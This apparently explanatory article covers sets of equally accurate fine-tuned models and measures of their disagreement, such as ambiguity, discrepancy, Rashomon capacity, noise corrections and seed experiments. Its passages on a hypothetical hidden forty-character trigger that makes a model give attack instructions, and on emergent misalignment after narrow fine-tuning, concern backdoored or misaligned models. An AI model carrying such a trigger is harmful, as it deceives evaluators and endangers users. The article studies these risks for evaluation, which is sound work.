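# Equally good fine-tuned models: how they differ in behaviour, how to map them, and whether one scale can compare them

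## What does it mean for fine-tuned models to be equally good?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers usually set in stages. They first train the network on a very large body of text, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as example conversations, until it answers questions, writes code or declines dangerous requests in the way they want.

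A developer who repeats that later stage from the same starting point, with the examples in a different order, gets a different model. Both models may pass every test the developer runs and still respond differently to a request unlike anything in the tests. Developers decide what to release largely by testing, so it matters how many different models would have passed and how much their behaviour differs. "Passed" and "different" could each mean several things here, so they need to be defined first.

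### Training terms

Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it predicts text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a chosen reward. It starts from a base model and produces a fine-tune. The base model may have only been pretrained, or it may already have gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on task instructions paired with the desired outputs.

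In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference-based methods use pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The categories overlap, since reinforcement learning from human feedback uses human preferences to build the grader. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper on AI alignment (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), argues that all these methods change the model's behaviour only indirectly, by changing the effective distribution of its training data.

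A developer can carry out any of them with a low-rank adapter, which reduces how many numbers have to be trained. The developer freezes the base model and trains only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 correction contain 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many.

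The loss is the number that training reduces. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the data. A training run is one execution of the procedure from start to finish, and the seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices. Fine-tuning runs from one base model share their starting weights, so the seed determines less than it does in training from scratch, mainly the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, such as an adapter's. A held-out test is a set of items that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for scoring.

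### The Rashomon effect and its other names

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that a class of functions often contains many different equations with "about the same minimum error rate". He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several observers give incompatible accounts of the same event. An analyst who uses one of these equations to identify the important variables might have identified different ones with another. D'Amour (2021) recounts in *Revisiting Rashomon*, a comment for the paper's twentieth anniversary, that Breiman used the effect to argue against drawing conclusions from simple models merely because they fit the data well.

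Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici introduced the term "Rashomon set" in 2019. It emphasises the set of equally good models as a collection with a boundary, whose size and contents one can study. A year later, D'Amour and 39 co-authors found that neural networks differing mostly in their seed agreed on the standard test but varied much more on stress tests. They called this "underspecification". Their term emphasises that the requirements, meaning the data and the loss, do not determine a single solution, much as a set of observations can be compatible with several contradictory causal models.

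The term "model multiplicity" emphasises consequences, often for a particular person. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) point out in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* that when equally valid models disagree about someone, that person's outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model as well as on the evidence. They also cite a more hopeful view, that having many good models makes it possible to choose a fairer or more interpretable one with little loss of accuracy.

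D'Amour, writing in 2021, reports that the problem did not fade as models improved over the preceding decade, because even a very accurate model does not have to process information in the right way. The gains in accuracy came from searching ever more complex spaces of models, and those spaces contain many more ways to do well on a test than researchers had imagined.

### From a loss margin to a release decision

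In its simplest form the Rashomon set contains every setting of the weights whose loss is at most a margin ε above the best achievable loss:

R(ε) = { w in W : L(w) ≤ L(w*) + ε }

W is the class of models under consideration, L(w) is the loss of the weights w on some stated data, and w* is a setting of the weights with the lowest loss in W. If the lowest loss is 1.80 and the margin ε is 0.02, every setting in W with a loss of 1.82 or less belongs to the Rashomon set. The set depends on W as well as ε. Two developers with the same base model, data and margin can have different Rashomon sets if one considers only rank-16 adapters and the other considers all possible changes to the weights, which is a much larger class. Nobody knows the true minimum for a large network, so researchers measure the margin from a baseline model they have trained.

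Loss is rarely the only thing of interest. Heilmann and colleagues therefore adopt a definition with several metrics, each with its own tolerance. Every metric δᵢ takes two models and returns the difference between them, and models h₁ and h₂ belong to the same Rashomon set if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every metric i.

Heilmann and colleagues describe this pairwise definition as all models within ε of the optimum, but the two are not quite equivalent, because two models can each match a third without matching each other. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, for example, models at 80.0% and 80.4% both match one at 80.2%, but they differ from each other by 0.4 points. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline avoids this problem, and Heilmann and colleagues do this when they construct their sets in practice.

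A developer deciding whether to release a fine-tune normally needs something else again, namely limits on the model's own scores. Write C(w) for its capability score and H(w) for the rate at which it gives harmful responses. The acceptance threshold is then a pair of conditions,

C(w) ≥ c and H(w) ≤ s,

and the acceptable set is everything in W that meets both. One condition alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a model that declines every request has a harmful-response rate of zero and no use. OpenAI, in its safety overview of the model GPT-6 Astra, accordingly looks at two measures together and claims a Pareto improvement (a gain that does not come at the other measure's expense) in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones.

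Falling short in one area can be enough to stop a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October debut of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Nearly two months later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

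A Rashomon set is defined by a tolerance around a baseline model, while an acceptable set is defined by absolute limits on capability (c) and safety (s). An acceptable set can therefore be empty if no model in the class is both capable enough and safe enough, whereas a Rashomon set always contains its baseline. Members of a Rashomon set also have nearly the same score. In an acceptable set with c at 80%, models scoring 81% and 95% can be equally acceptable, though they aren't equally good in any ordinary sense. Finally, finding a better baseline shifts the Rashomon set but doesn't change c and s, which the developer sets.

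Two models can count as equally good on average even if they differ too much on some of the data. Heilmann and colleagues study this in federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. In their worked example, three clients hold 1,000, 500 and 500 test items, and two models differ in accuracy by 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 on them. The weighted average difference is 0.0015, which is within the tolerance of 0.002, although the difference for the third client is not. Their stricter definition requires the difference to be within the tolerance for at least a share t of the clients. At t = 1 this must hold for every client, and the set of equally good models may be empty. For a language model, the clients could be languages or groups of users.

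Adding a condition can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it. D'Amour favours roughly this remedy, in the form of more precise requirements, for instance stress tests. It narrows the set only along the dimensions somebody has thought to measure.

### Weights, functions and measured behaviour

When people say that two fine-tunes "differ", they may be referring to the weights, the function or the measured behaviour. The weights are the stored numbers. The function is what those numbers compute, a probability for every possible continuation of every possible prompt. Measured behaviour is the result of testing the model with particular prompts, a particular sampling method and a particular grader.

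Models with different weights can compute exactly the same function. If someone swaps two units in a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing connections, many stored weights change but the outputs stay the same. Similarly, a low-rank adapter's correction is a product BA, which stays the same if B is replaced with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M of the right size. So the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave, and we can't count acceptable behaviours by counting acceptable weight settings.

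Different functions can in turn produce the same measured behaviour. They may agree on every test prompt but differ on others, or they may fail on different test prompts at the same overall rate. The same function can also produce different measurements, because language models usually draw their answers at random from the probabilities they compute. One model can get two different harmful-response rates when the same test is run twice, so a small gap between two fine-tunes doesn't prove that their functions differ in any way that matters.

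Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider not only the function a model computes but also the algorithm it uses to compute it. They argue that some low-loss weights solve the training problem in qualitatively different ways, and that these differences in internal algorithm make models behave differently outside the training distribution. They present this as their position, not as an established result. The weaker claim, that equal loss does not guarantee equal performance in other respects, does not depend on it.

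### Models that exist and models that training reaches

The acceptable set contains every setting of the weights that meets the threshold, even those no training run would produce. For example, a network with billions of weights very probably has a setting that makes it answer every prompt well except those containing one particular forty-character string, to which it responds with instructions for an attack. This setting meets the threshold if none of the test prompts contain the string, but there is no evident reason why ordinary fine-tuning on clean data would produce it.

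Heilmann and colleagues note that listing the whole set is computationally infeasible, so researchers work with a finite sample of its models, called an "empirical Rashomon set". The most common method is to train repeatedly from different random starting weights, discarding models that violate the constraints, until enough remain. In their own experiments, Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 candidates for each configuration, varying the starting weights, the number of training rounds and the number of clients in each round. They used networks with only one or two layers, partly to limit computation.

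A sample of this kind supports conclusions about the procedure that generated it. If a behaviour appears in none of 400 independent runs, at 95% confidence it would appear in at most about 0.7% of further runs of the same procedure. With 20 runs, a more realistic number for a large language model, the bound is about 14%. Neither figure limits how much of the acceptable set has the behaviour, because training does not reach each kind of solution in proportion to the volume it occupies in weight space.

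Which of the two collections matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing among its own fine-tuned models can mostly consider the models its pipeline produces. Someone who suspects that a supplier has planted a hidden trigger has to consider every model that would pass the test, including those that no training run would produce without tampering.

### How the size of the test limits the word "equal"

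A held-out test is only a sample of the inputs a model might receive, so its score has a sampling error. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 2,000 items, this is about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 78.2% to 81.8%. Two models that score 80% and 81% on a test of this size therefore cannot be ranked on those scores alone. If each model were tested on a separate sample, a one-point gap would need around 12,000 items per model to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

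Testing both models on the same items helps, because luck with easy or hard questions then affects both. The uncertainty in the comparison then depends on how many items one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 200 such items among the 2,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap is still inconclusive. The gap is distinguishable from chance only if there are about 100 such items or fewer, which means the models succeed and fail on nearly the same questions.

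Very small tolerances run into the same limit. In Heilmann and colleagues' worked example, a tolerance of 0.002 on 2,000 items allows a difference of four items. The numbers only illustrate the definitions, but for models at around 80% accuracy, the standard error of either score would be more than four times the tolerance, and membership of the set would depend a good deal on which items happened to be in the test. An absolute threshold c has the same problem. A model whose true accuracy is exactly c will pass about half the time, so a developer who tests many borderline fine-tunes and keeps the ones that pass will keep some that passed only by chance.

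Differences in rare harms are even harder to detect. If a fine-tuned model gives no harmful responses to 2,000 independent test prompts, its true rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 harmful responses per million. Another fine-tuned model with the same result could have a true rate close to zero.

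## How is the difference between two equally good models measured?

Two models with equal scores may be nearly identical or may fail in quite different ways, so comparing them requires another measurement. Heilmann and colleagues adopt a definition under which two models exhibit multiplicity if they are within the tolerance on every performance metric but differ by more than a chosen amount on a separate metric. The definition does not specify this separate metric. Some metrics require only the models' answers to a list of questions, while others require the models' probabilities for those answers. Free text has no fixed list of answers, so researchers have to sample each model repeatedly and grade what it writes.

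### Single answers

Pairwise disagreement is the share of test items on which two models give different answers. Write h(xᵢ) for model h's answer to item i, and let 1[...] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For n items,

disagreement(h₁, h₂) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h₁(xᵢ) ≠ h₂(xᵢ)].

With more than two models, researchers usually average the disagreement rate over all pairs. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) measures agreement instead, as the probability that two models drawn at random from the set give a patient the same diagnosis. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), engineers in industry call disagreement "churn" and try to reduce it because a new model that is no more accurate can still disrupt software built around the old one's predictions.

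An average over pairs of models gives little information about the worst case, so *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures that compare a whole set of acceptable models with one reference model h₀. Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least one acceptable model contradicts the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share of items on which any single acceptable model contradicts it.

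ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in where they take the maximum over models. Ambiguity takes it inside the sum, so a different model may contradict the reference on each item, whereas discrepancy takes it outside, so all the contradictions have to come from one model, as they would if a developer replaced the reference with that model.

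Suppose three models answer ten yes/no items. The reference model gets items 2 and 3 wrong. Model A's answers differ from the reference model's on items 1 and 2, and model B's differ on items 2 to 5.

| Model | Wrong on items | Score | Contradicts the reference on items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2, 3 | 8/10 | none |
| A | 1, 3 | 8/10 | 1, 2 |
| B | 4, 5 | 8/10 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

At least one of A and B contradicts the reference on each of items 1 to 5, so ambiguity is 5/10. B contradicts it on four items and A on two, so discrepancy, the larger share, is 4/10. The reference and A disagree on two of the ten items, and each of the other two pairs disagrees on four, so pairwise disagreement averages 0.33.

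The reference and B disagree as much as any two models with this accuracy can. Two models disagree on a yes/no item exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both have accuracy a, each is wrong on a share 1 − a of the items, so they can disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of them, and they reach that limit when they are never wrong on the same item. The limit is 40% of items at 80% accuracy and 10% at 95%. Marx and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the competing model's error rate may exceed the reference's by up to ε and the limit is twice the reference's error rate plus ε.

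The limit doesn't apply to ambiguity, which pools the contradictions of many models. Marx and colleagues construct an example in which four linear classifiers are each right on 75 of 100 points and any two differ on 50, but ambiguity is 100%. The limit also doesn't apply outside the test used to measure accuracy. Two models that both score 95% on that test could, in principle, disagree on every input of some other kind.

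The measured values also depend on how thoroughly researchers search for competing models. Marx and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested, using ProPublica's COMPAS data. For each person, they found the most accurate classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction from the reference classifier. They counted the person as ambiguous if this classifier's error rate was within one percentage point of the reference's. Ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. When they trained 1,100 classifiers by varying the settings of an ordinary training procedure, they found only 10% and 7%. Values from a sample of fine-tunes are therefore best read as lower bounds for the whole acceptable set.

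The three measures can give very different impressions of the same models. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned T0, a language model that had already gone through multitask instruction tuning, on tables of data rewritten as sentences. With 512 training examples from a German credit dataset, 40 fine-tunes with different seeds had an average accuracy of 72%. Their average pairwise disagreement was 7%, their discrepancy 12% and their ambiguity 23%. (Hamman and colleagues report "arbitrariness", the share of items on which any two models conflict, but this equals ambiguity whenever the reference belongs to the set.)

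Ambiguity is the same whether 1 of 40 models disagrees on an item or 20 do. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, derive the probability that a given person's prediction flips among the models in the set, which captures this difference. An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. In data on rearrest for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. Several models can also agree on an answer and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

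### Probabilities

Counting how often two models give different answers overstates some differences between them and misses others. Suppose each model outputs its more probable answer to a yes-or-no question. If one gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and the other 0.51, their answers differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99, both models answer "yes" and the large gap in probability isn't counted.

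One solution is to count only large changes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) redefines ambiguity and discrepancy so that an item counts only if its probability changes by at least δ, a threshold that the user of the measure has to choose. Another solution is to report the prediction range, which is the highest probability any model in the set gives to an answer minus the lowest. Among the 40 German credit fine-tunes, the range averaged 0.23.

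Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure that needs no cut-off. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution p is from another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if q gives little probability to answers that are likely under p. Write h(x) for the whole distribution that model h gives over the answers to item x. The Rashomon capacity of the item is then

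m(x) = 2^C(x), with C(x) = max over P of min over q of the P-weighted average of KL(h(x)‖q).

To calculate the capacity, one assigns a weight to each acceptable model (together these weights are P) and takes the models' weighted mean, q, which is the distribution closest to them on average. One then chooses the weights that make the average distance between q and the models as large as possible. The capacity is 1 if all models give the same probabilities. It equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some model is certain of it. For the models at 0.49 and 0.51 it is about 1.0002, but rounding their outputs to "no" and "yes" first raises it to 2. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting the capacity for both probabilities and decisions, because the two describe conflict between models differently.

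Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when the models' probabilities differ considerably. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, q gives each answer 0.5, C is 0.28 bits and the capacity is only 1.21. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the capacity is 1.44. The capacity is also a worst-case measure. For a yes/no item, the two most extreme models determine it completely, so one unusual fine-tune among a thousand can affect it as much as five hundred would.

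All of these measures require training several models, which takes a lot of computation. Hamman and colleagues propose using a single model to estimate how prone an item is to disagreement. They make small random changes to the item's internal representation, take the model's average confidence at the altered points and subtract the average change in confidence. On a dataset about adult incomes, this score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the disagreement they measured by retraining, compared with 0.62 for the model's confidence alone. On the German credit data, it did no better than confidence alone (0.54 compared with 0.57).

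For a language model, KL divergence can be applied at every step of a text, with the model's whole vocabulary of tokens as the possible answers. If p and p′ are the two models' distributions over the next token s, the divergence at one position is

Σ_s p(s | text so far) log( p(s | text so far) / p′(s | text so far) ),

and averaging over many positions gives a single number. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for models with 14 to 410 million weights, pretrained from scratch with different seeds. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the models became better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. A falling loss is therefore no sign that two training runs are converging on the same function.

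Earlier researchers compared models by correlating their surprisals, the negative log probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Fehlauer and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Two untrained models are nearly identical because both give almost equal probability to every token, but their surprisals have a correlation near zero because the remaining differences are random. Two models that have learned only word frequencies, and differ only in how strongly their predictions favour frequent words, have a correlation near one even though they give different probabilities.

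Per-token divergence requires a shared tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, which fine-tunes of one base model normally have. A greater weakness is that averaging over tokens hides where models differ. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds agreed much more on common words and function words than on rare words, nouns and verbs. Averaging can also hide a difference at a single important token. For example, one fine-tune might start to comply with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time and another 2% of the time, or 20 times as often, with both refusing otherwise. The divergence at the token that begins either a refusal or compliance is about 0.02 bits, but averaged over a 200-token answer with no other differences, it is about 0.0001 bits.

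### Open-ended text

Two replies to a request can share hardly any words and mean the same thing, and one model's replies to the same prompt vary from draw to draw. Researchers who want to compare the content of replies therefore draw several for each prompt and have a grader, often another language model, judge whether each one shows a certain behaviour. The resulting list of rates, one per prompt, is the model's behaviour profile. The Pearson correlation between two profiles a and b is

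r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² ),

where ā and b̄ are the average rates. If r is near 1, the behaviour is most common on the same prompts in both models. If it is near 0, knowing where one model misbehaves doesn't help to predict where the other will.

Profiles can also list kinds of behaviour instead of prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the "misalignment profiles" of models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. Models trained on obviously incorrect advice gave satirical or absurd answers more often than those trained on subtly incorrect advice. The comparison used only one seed per dataset, so this difference may come from the seed rather than the data.

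A correlation doesn't reflect the overall level of a behaviour. If one model gives harmful replies at twice the other's rate on every prompt, the correlation is still 1, so the average rates need reporting as well. Some prompts draw harmful replies from almost any model, and this alone produces a positive correlation between models that have little else in common. Each fine-tune's correlation with an unrelated model is a useful baseline for this reason. A per-prompt profile covers only one behaviour, and combining several behaviours into one number is a separate problem.

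### Sampling noise and Spearman's correction

Two copies of the same model will appear to differ if their answers are sampled at random. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no item 90% of the time, two draws from it will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Always taking the most probable answer removes this noise, but it also hides the rarer answers that users will sometimes get. A developer who keeps the randomness can measure how often the reference model disagrees with itself and use that rate as the baseline instead of zero.

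Noise lowers the correlation between behaviour profiles. A profile's reliability is the share of the variance in its measured rates that comes from real differences between prompts, not from chance. Two identical models have an expected correlation about equal to this reliability. Suppose a model's true harmful-response rate averages 20% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The reliability is then about 0.17 with 3 replies per prompt, 0.57 with 20 and 0.87 with 100. With 3 replies per prompt, the model's profile would therefore correlate with that of its own copy at only about 0.17.

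Small samples of this kind are common. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, draws 3 replies to each prompt, or 720 per model, and has a grader score each one from 0 to 10. The 720 replies may be plenty for estimating a model's average score, but 3 per prompt is very few for comparing models prompt by prompt.

A correction exists, and *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) traces the idea back at least to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Independent noise increases the variance of each profile but, on average, leaves their covariance unchanged. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and dividing undoes this:

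r_true = r_observed / √( reliability_a × reliability_b )

If the observed correlation is 0.80 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.80/0.9, or about 0.89. Noise explains a little under half of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect correlation, and the rest is an estimate of the real difference between the models.

Researchers estimate the reliability by randomly splitting each prompt's replies into two halves, building a profile from each half and correlating the two profiles. Because each profile uses only half the data, they then adjust the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.82 gives a reliability of 0.90.

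*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight models, measuring how irrelevant context in the prompt changed each model's results question by question. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, each model's profile of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models' profiles would therefore have been observed as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, which sampling noise alone couldn't explain. The eight models were not matched for accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence about equally good fine-tunes, but the same check would work for them.

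The correction assumes that the errors in the two profiles are independent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) adds that the correction is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations, and that low reliabilities make the result more uncertain. With reliabilities of 0.17, for example, the correction multiplies the observed correlation, and any error in it, by about six. Corrected values can exceed 1, and *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps them at 1. A capped value is weak evidence that two profiles are identical. The correction also does not remove a grader's consistent mistakes, because they recur in both halves of the data and so are counted as reliable measurement.

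### The choice of prompts

Every measure in this section depends on a list of prompts and misses any difference that those prompts don't elicit. A fine-tune with a hidden forty-character trigger, like the one imagined earlier, matches its harmless counterpart on all of these measures unless a prompt in the list contains the trigger.

Less contrived differences can also be hard to find. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports how seven models responded to 6,000 prompts. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, and 18 of those drew one from all seven. The other 491, about 8% of the list, are the only prompts that distinguish between the models. If the list contained only those prompts, the models would appear to disagree on every item. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family, and no others, gave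 harmful responses. A random sample of 100 prompts would have about an even chance of missing all 43. The dataset has roughly one response per model and prompt, so chance probably accounts for some of the apparent differences.

The choice of questions can also change the estimated rate of a behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that misalignment rates were 6% on 48 pre-registered questions, against 20% in the comparison, and suggests that the choice of questions caused the difference.

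Even when a test includes the right prompt, a few sampled answers may not reveal the behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Judged on their single most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These percentages are sensitive to errors by the automated judge, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would be enough to flag about 63% of requests. But they show how two models that score the same on one answer per request can differ over many.

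Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is rarely practical, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, draw k answers from this altered version and give each harmful answer xⱼ a weight to compensate:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σⱼ ( p(xⱼ) / q(xⱼ) ) · 1[xⱼ is harmful],

where p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the original and altered models. They report that 500 draws are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

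## How differently do equally accurate models behave on new inputs?

Two models' accuracy on a test limits how much they can disagree on that test but not on other inputs, so researchers have to measure disagreement there experimentally. The basic design has hardly changed since 2019. Researchers train many copies of a model with different seeds, check that they score similarly on an in-distribution test, and then give them inputs that the test didn't cover.

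### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights, which had gone through pretraining only, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

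On 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source, every fine-tune scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on an average of 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526. On the other 2,763 pairs (28%), whether a fine-tune was right depended on its seed, even though the seed hardly affected the overall score.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a dataset built to detect a shortcut. In MNLI, a first sentence that contains all the words of the second usually entails it, so a model can do well by answering "entails" for every such pair, regardless of word order. HANS includes pairs on which this shortcut works and pairs on which it fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

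On overlapping pairs where "entails" was correct, the fine-tunes scored between 93% and 98%. Where it was wrong, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%. HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The spread was very wide for four of the five kinds of sentence in this group:

| What makes the shortcut fail | Example of a false inference | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
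|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
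| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The fine-tunes that did better on these pairs must have used some information about sentence structure that the worse ones ignored. Answering "entails" less often could also raise a model's score here, but it can't explain much of the spread, because every fine-tune scored at least 93% on the overlapping pairs where "entails" was the right answer.

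McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves) and that training doesn't favour any of them over the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work in which the more successful of these fine-tuned models lay in different low-loss regions from the less successful ones.

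### Stress tests on larger systems

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues applied the same design to image classifiers, medical systems and language models of the kind companies were putting into products, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). D'Amour realised only afterwards that Breiman's 2001 paper already contained a small version of the experiment.

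For images, they trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They stress-tested both groups on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across its models in brackets.

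| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. The same was true for BiT on photographs with altered contrast. The corrupted tests reuse ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so sampling error in a single score is only about 0.2 points. Scores on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted which models would score best on corrupted ones.

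The models disagreed on individual answers more often on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but most of the increase could come simply from ObjectNet being harder. Two BiT fine-tunes disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet photographs and 25.3% of ObjectNet ones, while their error rate rose from 13.8% to 48.0%. Disagreement was about half the error rate on both tests, and for ResNet-50 it was about two-thirds on both. A permutation test gives better evidence that the seed has an effect. The models' accuracies on ObjectNet were more spread out than they would be if errors fell at random among the models (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and smaller for BiT), but their accuracies on ImageNet were not.

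The medical examples were smaller, with ten fine-tunes each. D'Amour and colleagues tested classifiers for diabetic eye disease on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the classifiers had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For classifiers of skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could easily explain this for most skin types, though less easily for one (p = 0.03).

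D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-weight version of the language model BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. To look for a gender shortcut, they compared how similar "a doctor is walking" scored to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the difference between the two scores with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

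The 100 fine-tunes did almost equally well on the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings, but their correlation with the employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out who a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy and reliance on gender were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 on the two tasks. A model could evidently do these tasks well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

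Some of this variation may come from the tests. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) also saw gender-bias scores vary widely between seeds, but they suspect small and poorly written benchmarks more than real differences in bias. The same worry is reasonable for D'Amour and colleagues' results, but their fine-tunes clustered by the pretrained checkpoint they came from. Purely random measurement error wouldn't produce that clustering, though a quirk in the sentence templates could.

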